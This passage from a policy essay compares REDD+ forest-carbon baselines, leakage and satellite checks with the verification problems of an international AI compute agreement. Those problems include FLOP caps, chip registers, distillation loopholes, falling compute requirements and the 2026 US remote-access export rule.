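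A five-year baseline turns such a spike into credits. Suppose a region normally loses 100 hectares a year and loses 150 in the last year before it joins. Its average becomes 110. If clearing then returns to 100, the region earns credits for 10 hectares a year, or 50 hectares over a five-year crediting period. Those are the same 50 hectares that landowners cleared early, and buyers can use the credits to justify their own emissions. A sudden rise in clearing may instead be what persuades a government to join, but the baseline is too high either way. An AI agreement that measured cuts against each country's recent computing would likewise reward a build-up before signing.

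Evidence on what the regional programmes have achieved is only starting to appear. *Who gets credit for reduced deforestation?* (2026) compares the Indonesian province of East Kalimantan, one of the first to receive results-based payments for a whole province, with a synthetic control. It found no statistically significant effect over the 2019–2024 crediting period and the two years before it, which were included to allow for anticipation. With only one province, the test could have missed a modest effect. But Indonesia was reforming its national forest policy during those years, so a baseline built from the province's own past would have credited East Kalimantan with any fall in deforestation that the national reforms caused.

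## Would an AI agreement need a baseline at all?

Whether an AI agreement needs a baseline depends on what states promise. Measuring what East Kalimantan's programme achieved requires an estimate of how much forest the province would have lost without it. If a treaty required training runs to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP, an inspector would need no such estimate, only a comparison of each run's compute with that limit.

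### Fixed limits and promises to do less

| Promise | What inspectors would compare | Does it rest on a counterfactual? |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a fixed number of FLOP | The run and the limit | No |
| Declare all AI chips | The list and the chips they find | No |
| Cut compute to 20 per cent below last year's level | Two counts, a year apart | No |
| Keep compute 30 per cent below plan | The chips and the plan | Yes |
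| Slow down AI development | Actual progress and the progress that would have happened | Yes |
| Accept payment for chips not built | The chips and the number the state would have built | Yes |

Suppose a state has 1 million AI chips and plans to double them to 2 million within two years. It declares that it planned to triple them to 3 million, and promises to stay 30 per cent below that. The promise allows it 2.1 million chips, so it can carry out its real plan, buy another 100,000 chips, and still comply. If other states pay it for each chip it gave up, they will pay for 900,000 chips that it never meant to buy. Inspectors could count every chip perfectly and still not detect that the declared plan was inflated.

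A fixed limit of 1.5 million chips would make the same state give up 500,000 chips, whatever it said about its intentions. A limit of 2.5 million would not constrain it, so a fixed limit can also be useless. Judging whether a limit changed anything still requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, but the two sides can tell who has complied without agreeing on that estimate.

States can still gain by exaggerating their plans before an agreement is signed. A state that is behind could argue for a higher limit by claiming it was about to catch up, much as Guyana justified its reference level by pointing to future mines and roads. A cap on the size of each training run is less open to this argument than a cap on each country's total chips, because the same limit can apply to every country.

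The public debate is mostly about pace. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, that Amodei wanted outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver, so that companies could coordinate on safety. Outside evaluators can measure how fast a company's models are improving if it gives them internal data, but checking a promise to slow down also requires an estimate of how fast the models would have improved without it.

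Negotiators might use the existing trend as the faster path, but estimates of the trend differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate of 4.1-fold a year for notable models. Over two years, compute would grow about 25-fold at the first rate and 17-fold at the second. A company that promised to be 30 per cent below the higher trend after two years could therefore keep its promise by following the lower one.

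Negotiators can avoid this by turning a slowdown into a schedule of fixed limits. They might let the largest permitted run double each year. After two years the limit would be 4 times the starting size, compared with 25 times on the faster trend. Inspectors would need to know only the current year's limit.

### The opening declaration

Under a fixed cap, a state can gain by understating what it already has. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty written for MIRI (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), gives each state 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities and send a register of them to an international technical body. The register lists the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and how they connect to each other. The state then updates the register every 90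 days, but the updates will not reveal a chip it left off the first list.

Governments reporting on their forests have the opposite incentive, to overstate, because a higher baseline earns them more. An overstated chip count is easier to catch than an understated one, because inspectors can ask to see the chips a government claims to have, but would have to find the ones it left out.

Scher and colleagues think that hidden sites with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. They also calculate that 16 H100s running efficiently would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's cap. At that rate, 1,000 hidden chips would reach the cap in 12 days but need more than three years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which 10,000 chips could finish in four months.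 So a reserve small enough that it might escape detection could break the cap within two weeks, though it would take years to match a much larger run.

This reserve does not shrink as the world makes more chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They are replying to people who expect new, monitored chips to outnumber the old ones so heavily that the old stock stops mattering.

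States would also have time to prepare. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments expecting a ban may stockpile chips to keep an unmonitored reserve. Landowners may have done something similar when they cleared forest just before regional programmes began. Barnett adds that governments may refuse to let an agreement cover the chips in sensitive military data centres. Even a state with nothing to hide would then struggle to prove it to a rival that cannot enter its bases. An agreement that exempted such sites would leave an unknown number of chips uncounted from the start.

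Scher and colleagues reject a purely voluntary register because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Outsiders could use the factory records that Scher and Thiergart would use to track chips to check the opening figure years later, much as they can use old satellite images for forests. But the satellite archive is open to anyone, whereas chip makers and their customers hold the sales records.

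The draft treaty also counts a broken chip as working until the technical body has certified its destruction, so an owner can't claim to have scrapped a chip and then move it to a hidden site.

### Which computation counts?

Even with a complete list of chips, inspectors need to know which computation to count towards a FLOP limit. After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score determines how its weights change. They may also train it on synthetic data, which is written by another model. In distillation, they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Most projects also include failed runs.

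The European Commission had to settle these questions for the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Under its guidance, companies should generally count all the computation that contributed to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and private synthetic data. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it should count the computation for all 100. Industry lobbyists opposed counting synthetic data, partly because companies seldom use everything they generate. But companies can leave out the training of the teacher model, and experiments that only taught their staff something, which would seem to include many failed runs.

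Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose counting everything a developer spends on the way to the final system, including abandoned attempts. They consider distillation the most important loophole, and their example is V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that became famous for a training budget of about $6 million. By their account, V3 learned partly from a more powerful DeepSeek model, and the budget left out the cost of training this teacher model. They describe the Commission's June 2025 draft as counting teacher models, so the final guidance is weaker on distillation.

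The loophole can be large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early case where a student model kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities using 3 per cent of the compute. If a student could always do this, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that didn't count the teacher's training compute would allow models nearly as good as ones trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The table shows how much the rules matter for one invented project, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

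| Activity | Compute used | Count pre-training only | EU guidance | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the final model | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Training the teacher | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Failed runs | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
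| Total | 46 | 5 | 9 | 45 |

The project is below the European threshold under two of the rules and 4.5 times above it under the third. Forest developers had a similar choice among approved methods, and the highest baseline those methods gave was on average 14 times the lowest. But the forest methods forecast clearing that never happened, so no later evidence could show which was right. Every number in this table describes computation that took place, and the company's logs should contain it. If states agree on one rule, an inspector with access to the logs can reproduce the count. The danger is in leaving the rule vague or letting each company choose its own.

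The EU guidance leaves some room of this kind. A company may use any method of estimation as long as, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. The invented company could report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true count was 11.7 × 10²⁴, which is above the threshold. That margin of error may be tolerable for a rule that triggers paperwork and safety tests, but it would be a poor basis for accusing another country of breaking a treaty.

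MIRI's draft partly closes the distillation loophole by capping each training run at 10²⁴ FLOP, including failed attempts and runs that train a teacher model. But it defines a run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, which would leave out the computation used to generate synthetic data. Companies could also use older models as teachers. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Their draft limits further training of such models to 10²³ FLOP. For any new run above 10²² FLOP, it also requires inspectors to approve the code and allows only techniques on an agreed list. That list could exclude particular ways of generating data.

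The definition of a single operation matters too. The draft's figures for the H100 imply that the chip can do about twice as many 8-bit calculations a second as 16-bit ones, which are more precise. If a treaty counted in 16-bit equivalents, a company could halve its reported total by switching to 8-bit. The draft uses whichever count is higher, and the EU counts every operation equally.

Some exemptions are worth having, even though companies could abuse them. Casper and colleagues would exempt work aimed only at reducing risks to society, so that a cap doesn't discourage safety testing, but they would require developers to justify each claim in a report that auditors could check. They would also exempt models and data that anyone can already get for free. A developer could exploit this by publishing a half-trained model and then building on it, so they suggest counting anything the same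 developer released in roughly the previous six months towards the cap. Their definition of a developer includes companies with a formal partnership, but it would miss informal favours between companies in two friendly countries, which are more likely to be a problem under a treaty than under a domestic law.

Inspectors can check a reported total by calculating it in two ways, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. One calculation uses the number of chips, their speed and their running time, and the other uses the design of the model. For a standard large language model, pre-training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 340 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the run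 of 10,000 chips for 90 days described earlier. If the company declared only 200 billion parameters, the second method would give 1.8 × 10²⁵, and the company would have to explain the difference. The formula needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters at a time, as many now do.

Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. They don't expect any definition to last, because each one gives developers a reason to design systems that technically meet it while avoiding its purpose. They say their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

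### Why a fixed cap weakens over time

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite this treaty as a precedent for a numerical cap. But unlike a kiloton, which is always the same amount of explosive energy, a given number of FLOP yields more capability as algorithms improve.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this algorithmic progress both as the fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability and as the gain in capability from a fixed amount of compute. Most published estimates use the fall in compute. A widely cited 2024 study put that fall at about 3 times a year. In the February 2026 Epoch AI post, the researcher Anson Ho gives a personal best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might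 Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16 to 60 times a year for 2023–2025.

The MIRI figure is higher partly because it includes post-training and measures how little compute a developer needs to match a capability that someone has already reached. That is the relevant rate for a cap meant to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. The next table shows how long a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would block a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, if progress continued at each rate. The last column shows when 16 H100s, the largest group the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, could train the same model in a year or less.

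| Yearly fall in compute needed | The model fits under the cap after | 16 chips could train it in a year after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.3 years |

These estimates are weak. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend, so researchers often fit a line through a handful of models. Ho says a critic found that one of Ho's earlier estimates could be up to nine times too fast. Developers also train models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates progress.

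A more fundamental doubt is whether the trend would continue under a cap. Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as its predecessor in a very small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. The paper concludes that two changes of this kind could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. If so, much of that progress depended on scaling up, and a cap that stopped scaling would slow algorithmic progress too.

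That would help a treaty, but the evidence is thin. The experiments used no more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho also points out that capabilities improved during the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better training data is the more likely explanation. A cap on FLOP would not stop companies from improving their data. Treaty designers should assume that algorithms will keep improving, because a cap that fell too slowly would fail even if everyone complied.

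### Who would lower the cap?

If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, a treaty body would have to cut its compute cap by the same factor to hold capabilities steady. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 10²² FLOP after two years, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week. As the cap fell, monitoring would have to cover smaller and smaller groups of chips. Barnett thinks that regulating AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

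Scher and colleagues want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, as well as large training runs. They consider this regrettable but necessary, because limiting only compute or only algorithms would let progress continue through the other. They also worry about sudden jumps like the transformer, which alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. To check compliance with the research ban, inspectors would have to rely mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which are much weaker evidence than a count of chips.

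Their draft also lets the head of the technical body change the cap immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lasts only 30 days unless an executive council approves it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto, so either could let an emergency cut lapse. Casper and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds every three or six months.

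The European threshold shows how hard it can be to change a number after it becomes law. It dates from 2023, and the Commission can revise it without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare local companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although dozens of models were about to pass the threshold.

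Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower a threshold, but the pressure in Europe was to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because the lower one would cover more models than regulators could examine, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. That is reasonable for a rule that selects models for scrutiny, but a treaty that bans dangerous models would have to keep its threshold below the level that had become dangerous, however many companies that affected.

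One of their proposals is that a threshold could follow the largest known training runs, for example by staying at a tenth of their size. This would be harmful in such a treaty, because a country could raise the cap for everybody by training a larger model.

Fixed caps therefore move the guesswork from judging compliance to setting the next cap. Both sides would argue about one shared estimate of algorithmic progress instead of each forecasting its own behaviour, which gives them less room to cheat. But a FLOP cap hurts a country with plenty of chips and weaker algorithms more than one with better algorithms, so the two would have reasons to favour different estimates. The evidence is currently uncertain enough to support either.

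## Does restraint in one place move the activity elsewhere?

A scheme that protects forest has to subtract leakage from what it saved:

net result = gross reduction × (1 − leakage rate)

Suppose a reserve prevents 1,000 hectares of clearing inside its boundary and causes 300 hectares of extra clearing outside. The leakage rate is 30 per cent, and the net reduction in clearing is 700 hectares. The rate is hard to measure because satellites show all the clearing outside the boundary, but not how much of it would have happened without the reserve. A leakage rate therefore depends on a counterfactual, just as a baseline does.

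### How clearing moves

The simplest kind of leakage is activity shifting, in which farmers or loggers kept out of a reserve clear land elsewhere. Small farmers rarely move far, so monitors can start by checking the land around the reserve.

Market leakage happens through prices, without anyone having to relocate. When a reserve takes timber off the market, the price rises and other producers, possibly on another continent, cut more. How much more depends on how strongly producers and buyers respond to the price. Suppose a 1 per cent price rise leads other producers to sell 0.6 per cent more timber and buyers to buy 0.4 per cent less. If the reserve withholds 100,000 cubic metres from a large market, the price rises until other producers supply an extra 60,000 cubic metres and buyers buy 40,000 less, so 60 per cent of the timber has leaked. The share of the carbon that leaks may be higher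 or lower, because some producers destroy much more forest than others for each cubic metre they sell.

Both kinds can stay inside a country or cross its border, which determines which accounts include them. In the next table, a reserve prevents 1,000 hectares of clearing, but 150 hectares are cleared elsewhere in the same province instead, 250 in other provinces and 100 abroad.

| Area the account covers | Leakage it includes (hectares) | Reported saving | True saving |
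|---|---|---|---|
| The reserve | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| The province | 150 | 850 | 500 |
| The country | 400 | 600 | 500 |
| The world | 500 | 500 | 500 |

When a scheme credits a whole country, nobody has to estimate domestic leakage, because the national deforestation total already includes the 400 hectares. The neighbouring country may report the 100 hectares cleared on its land in its own figures, but this doesn't reduce the first country's result, and the only effect is that the neighbour loses a payment it might have earned.

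### What researchers have measured

Vietnam's forests began to recover in the early 1990s, after the government restricted logging. *Forest transition in Vietnam and displacement of deforestation abroad* (Meyfroidt and Lambin, 2009) estimates that Vietnam displaced about 49 million cubic metres of logging to other countries between 1987 and 2006, equal to roughly 39 per cent of the regrowth. About half of the imported wood was illegal.

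Meyfroidt and Lambin attributed 58 per cent of the displacement to the restrictions on logging and the rest to growing consumption and exports. Leakage in the strict sense, meaning displacement caused by policy, was therefore about 23 per cent of the regrowth. Vietnam's exports of wood products equalled 84 per cent of the displaced wood, so foreign buyers shared the responsibility. A forest account covering only Vietnam would show the regrowth but not the logging displaced abroad.

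In 2006 the main soy traders in Brazil agreed not to buy soy grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon, a pact known as the soy moratorium. *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the pact prevented 18,000 square kilometres of clearing in its first decade, give or take 9,000. *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation in Brazil* (Villoria, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) estimates that extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil would cancel 43 to 50 per cent of the savings from existing and proposed policies of this kind. Leakage abroad was insignificant, because the soy production that left Brazil moved to existing farmland in the United States.

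A national account would record nearly all the leakage from Brazilian soy but none of the leakage from Vietnamese timber. The effect of restraint in one place depends on who takes over production and what they have to destroy to do it.

Averages give a sense of scale but hide this variety. A meta-analysis by Pan, Kim and colleagues (2020) put average leakage in the forest sector at about 40 per cent. Most such figures come from economic models of timber markets, so they are a weak guide to leakage where forest is cleared for cattle. Schneider, Lauer and colleagues (2025) write in *Inputs to the draft ART TREES 3.0 standard* that international leakage is well established and large enough to matter. They work at the Oeko-Institut, a German environmental research institute that has long criticised weak carbon credits.

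### What the carbon standards deduct

Under Verra's older methods, developers mostly checked for activity shifting. They drew a "leakage belt" around the project, forecast how much clearing would happen there anyway, and deducted any clearing above the forecast. This has the same weakness as the project baselines. Suppose a belt would have lost 200 hectares without the project, and farmers displaced by the project raise that to 300. If the developer forecast 500, the report shows no leakage.

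Verra's standard has used fixed discounts of 20, 40 or 70 per cent for market leakage from reduced logging, depending on how much carbon loggers would release per cubic metre in the forests they moved to. These discounts are within the range of research estimates, but the standard does not require developers to count leakage outside the host country.

TREES, the standard for governments, deducts a flat percentage from a state or province's credits for leakage when it joins without the rest of its country. The 2021 version deducts at most 20 per cent, and the rate falls to zero as the programme approaches the whole national forest. Guyana's programme was national, so its auditors held back credits only for uncertainty and reversals. Schneider and colleagues agree that leakage should fall as the covered area grows, but they found no justification for the rates in the September 2025 draft of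 the next version and judged them too low compared with most published estimates. The draft also had no deduction for leakage across borders, although the Paris Agreement's carbon market requires one. Schneider and colleagues accept that international leakage is hard to estimate and propose using a cautious figure from the plausible range.

If a province prevents 1 million tonnes of emissions and the standard deducts 20 per cent for leakage when the true rate is 45 per cent, the province receives 800,000 credits for a real saving of 550,000 tonnes, or about 1.5 times what it saved. This error is serious but much smaller than the errors in project baselines, which averaged a factor of about four. The two errors multiply, so a project with both would have claimed nearly six times what it saved.

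People who are no longer allowed to clear a forest can also degrade it instead of clearing elsewhere. The TREES draft allows a country to leave out emissions from degradation when they are less than 10 per cent of those from deforestation. Schneider and colleagues object that such an increase in degradation would not be counted until the next crediting period, and then only if degradation had risen in absolute terms.

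### Renting a chip instead of importing it

Computation moves far more easily than logging. A company that can't train a model in one country can send its data and code to rented chips in another, without moving crews or building roads. American export policy, which has tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China since October 2022, is the closest thing to a test of this.

For four years the policy had a gap that let a Chinese company rent in Malaysia the same Nvidia chip it could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency in the US Commerce Department, had concluded in January 2009 that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

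Many Chinese companies use computing power outside China. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32 per cent of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China. She worked from known owners and tenants because no public data exist. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63 per cent. She also cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Chinese companies rent 23 per cent of China's total computing power abroad in 2026, a share that could reach 32 per cent in 2027.

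These figures show that a register of chips inside China would have substantially undercounted the computing power available to Chinese companies. If about 23 per cent of the total was abroad, the full total was 1.3 times the domestic one. The gap between 32 and 63 per cent comes from tenants' ordinary commercial secrecy, and a treaty could give them more reason to hide their use.

The business could also move to other countries. In early November 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips to rent in Europe (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026). Other companies hurried to sign contracts before the US government could act (The Business Times, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026).

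### The US remote-access rule

BIS closed much of the gap on 19 November 2026. Its new rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world if they know the data centre will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers supply to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

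"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 16,000 units, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would take 39 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the training cap in MIRI's draft treaty, and more than a year to perform 10²⁵. The threshold is low by commercial standards, and Garcia Herrero thinks it covers almost any AI data centre, but it would be too high to enforce a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

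Several features anticipate evasion:

- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider can't escape by dividing 2,000 chips among four connected buildings.
- The licence requirement also applies when a data centre changes its use. An operator that bought chips for local customers needs a licence before it starts serving Chinese ones above the threshold.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.
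- Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whoever the tenant is, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports.

The BIS rule applies according to who uses the chips, wherever the chips are. Forest accounts instead assign each hectare to the country where the trees stood. Under a rule like the BIS one, the UN would have to count the logging behind Vietnam's imported wood against Vietnam. That would capture international leakage, but it would require tracing every shipment. BIS faces the same burden and passes it to exporters and data centres, which have to investigate who owns their customers.

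The rule still has gaps. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or videos for users of shopping and social media sites, though the chips that run them could also train a model. It depends on what the exporter or operator knows, which gives customers a reason to hide behind intermediaries. It covers only chips within reach of American law, so a Chinese company could rent Chinese-made chips abroad. Officials will judge licence applications case by case, and the rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so it is not yet clear how strict the rule will be.

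The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also puts pressure on host governments. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new chip licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. Within days, Malaysian data-centre operators had received advice not to host or serve seven companies on US blacklists, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Countries where displaced logging ends up face no comparable pressure under REDD+.

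### Where the freed chips go

The rule makes some tenants leave, but their chips stay in the racks. The hourly rent for an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to fill the space.

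Chips became scarcer for buyers on the other side of the barrier. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that black-market prices for a rack of B300s had surged to $2.8 million by 9 November. A working barrier should produce this pattern of prices rising for excluded buyers while falling for everyone else. However, a few weeks of prices is weak evidence, and some of the movement came before the rule took effect.

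This is market leakage, with compute in place of timber. The US government doesn't object to it, because the policy aims to limit China and American companies get cheaper chips. It would be a problem for an agreement meant to limit AI training everywhere. If the United States and China both stopped large training runs, their idle chips would become cheap to rent, and a company in a third country could afford a larger run. Negotiators would have to restrict how the chips are used, wherever the customer is, because restricting only their own companies' training would leave the capacity for sale. Member states would also need to bind their companies when they work abroad, or a developer could move its training to a country that had not signed.

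### Other ways to gain the same capability

The draft rule on forest degradation addresses a problem similar to one in AI, where developers can also replace a restricted activity with an unrestricted one. If an agreement restricts large training runs, for example, developers can still improve models in other ways.

Chinese developers have turned to distillation, training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, partly to offset the chip restrictions. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) and found increasingly sophisticated methods for doing this. Because the stronger models belong to foreign competitors, a count of the Chinese developers' own chips would not include the computation used to train the American models.

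Developers can also substitute better designs for computation. In late November the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, the design replaced a large part of the computation that a bigger model would have needed.

Recent delays suggest that better engineering can only partly substitute for chips. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Z.AI missed its November date for releasing a model of about three trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The new rule could push the release into 2027. Both companies have an interest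 in describing the restrictions as harmful or harmless, depending on the audience, so these accounts deserve some caution.

The Z.AI case also shows that restraining the leading developers can slow the ones who might take their place. Distillation depends on someone else building stronger models and selling access to them. If an agreement stopped the leaders, their followers would still have the models already released, but no newer ones to distill from. Projections that assume followers will keep closing the gap at today's speed may therefore understate how well an agreement would work.

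MIRI proposes banning research into better algorithms to block this kind of substitution. Like forest degradation, this research is harder to monitor than the main activity.

### When one country is enough

The leakage formula assumes that total harm is the sum of the harm from each place. This is true of carbon, because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. If nine countries protect their forests and half of the clearing they prevent moves to a tenth country that does not, half of the benefit remains.

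The risk that somebody will build an AI system nobody can control depends mainly on the most capable model anywhere. Suppose ten countries each carry out one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP a year. If nine of them stop, this risk may fall only slightly, because the tenth still carries out a run of the same size.

| | All ten train | Nine stop | Nine stop and the tenth rents some of their chips |
|---|---|---|---|
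| Total training compute (10²⁶ FLOP) | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Largest single run (10²⁶ FLOP) | 1 | 1 | 5 |

In the middle column, nothing leaks and total compute falls by 90 per cent, but the largest run is as big as before. In the last column, the leakage rate is 44 per cent. A forest scheme with that rate would still have achieved something, but here the largest run is five times bigger than before.

This argument is strongest for the loss-of-control risk that motivates MIRI. For other risks, the total amount of AI activity matters more. If nine countries stop, criminals who want help with a cyberattack have fewer models to choose from, and workers in those countries may have longer to adapt. An incomplete agreement can also provide more time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. They think the next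 country would probably need a couple of years if the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere.

Those estimates compare how far behind each country's best models are today, and how the gaps would change is uncertain. The followers would no longer have leaders to learn from, as described above, but they could hire researchers from the companies that had stopped. The value of two years would depend almost entirely on whether governments used them to solve the safety problems.

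### Dealing with countries that don't join

Because the chip industry is concentrated, an AI agreement can work through a few suppliers. Forest negotiators never had that option, since anyone with a chainsaw can clear a hectare. Downing reported that before the November rule, Nvidia had set its cloud partners a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota for rentals, so one company's sales terms affected data centres in many countries. Large sites also need a lot of electricity, which makes them harder to move or hide than a few racks.

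Scher and colleagues propose using this position in stages. They expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states, some because they had come to understand the risks. Members would receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Reluctant states would face economic sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If a state outside the agreement still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt the project.

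The plan has a sound core, because a country without advanced chips can't easily replace everyone else's restraint. It also has serious weaknesses.

The coalition needs China, but the controls meant to strengthen the coalition now target China. Once China exports its own advanced chips, Washington can no longer decide alone who goes without them. That point is still some way off. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of the leading Huawei and Cambricon chips 55 to 75 per cent below that of the H100, and notes that AI developers have to share limited Chinese manufacturing capacity with phone and car companies. She also notes that China has leverage through rare earths and that its trade truce with the United States expires on 10 January 2027. A rule that one rival imposes on the other can be withdrawn or traded away in trade talks.

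Legitimacy is another difficulty. The draft's executive council starts with two members, so Brazil or India would face penalties for ignoring limits they had no vote on. The REDD+ rules, by contrast, came from a consensus of more than 190 parties, and a country that stays out loses only the chance of payment. Countries could therefore join easily, but they could also easily ignore it. An AI agreement that has to stop every large run can't be that lenient, but harsher terms may drive a determined government into secrecy.

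The power to disrupt a project is the most dangerous part of the plan. Sabotaging a data centre in a country that never signed the treaty could start a war, and the coalition would have to act on intelligence that might be wrong. Scher and colleagues accept risks like these because they consider a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable. A government that thinks extinction is much less likely would have little reason to accept them, and might prefer an agreement that lets some AI development move elsewhere.

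## Can satellites settle a dispute about what is on the ground?

A coalition that threatened to disrupt a secret AI project would first have to find it, and satellites would supply part of the evidence. The longest public record of outsiders checking governments from orbit comes from forests. Since 2008 anyone has been able to download free images from Landsat, an American satellite programme, so no country can stop foreigners from measuring its trees. Even so, people have argued for years about what those images show.

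### From pixels to hectares

A Landsat image divides the ground into pixels 30 metres on a side, about 11 to the hectare. For each pixel, the satellite records how much sunlight the ground reflects in several bands of visible and infrared light. Leaves absorb red light and strongly reflect near-infrared, while bare soil reflects more red and less near-infrared. When a farmer clears forest for pasture, the readings change abruptly.

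Analysts discard cloudy pixels, which make up a large share of rainforest images, and combine the rest into one record for the year. They train a program on places whose condition they already know, then use it to estimate how much tree canopy covers each pixel. They map canopy loss by comparing one year with the next.

Counting the loss pixels and multiplying by 0.09 hectares per pixel carries the map's errors into the total. Suppose a map marks 10,000 hectares as cleared in a region of 1 million. Analysts check random points against sharper images and find real clearing at 90 per cent of the points inside the marked area and 0.5 per cent of those outside it. The best estimate is then 9,000 hectares plus 0.5 per cent of 990,000, or 13,950 hectares. The pixel count was 28 per cent too low, even though the map was right about 90 per cent of the area it marked, because rare misses add up over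 such a large area.

### One set of images, several totals

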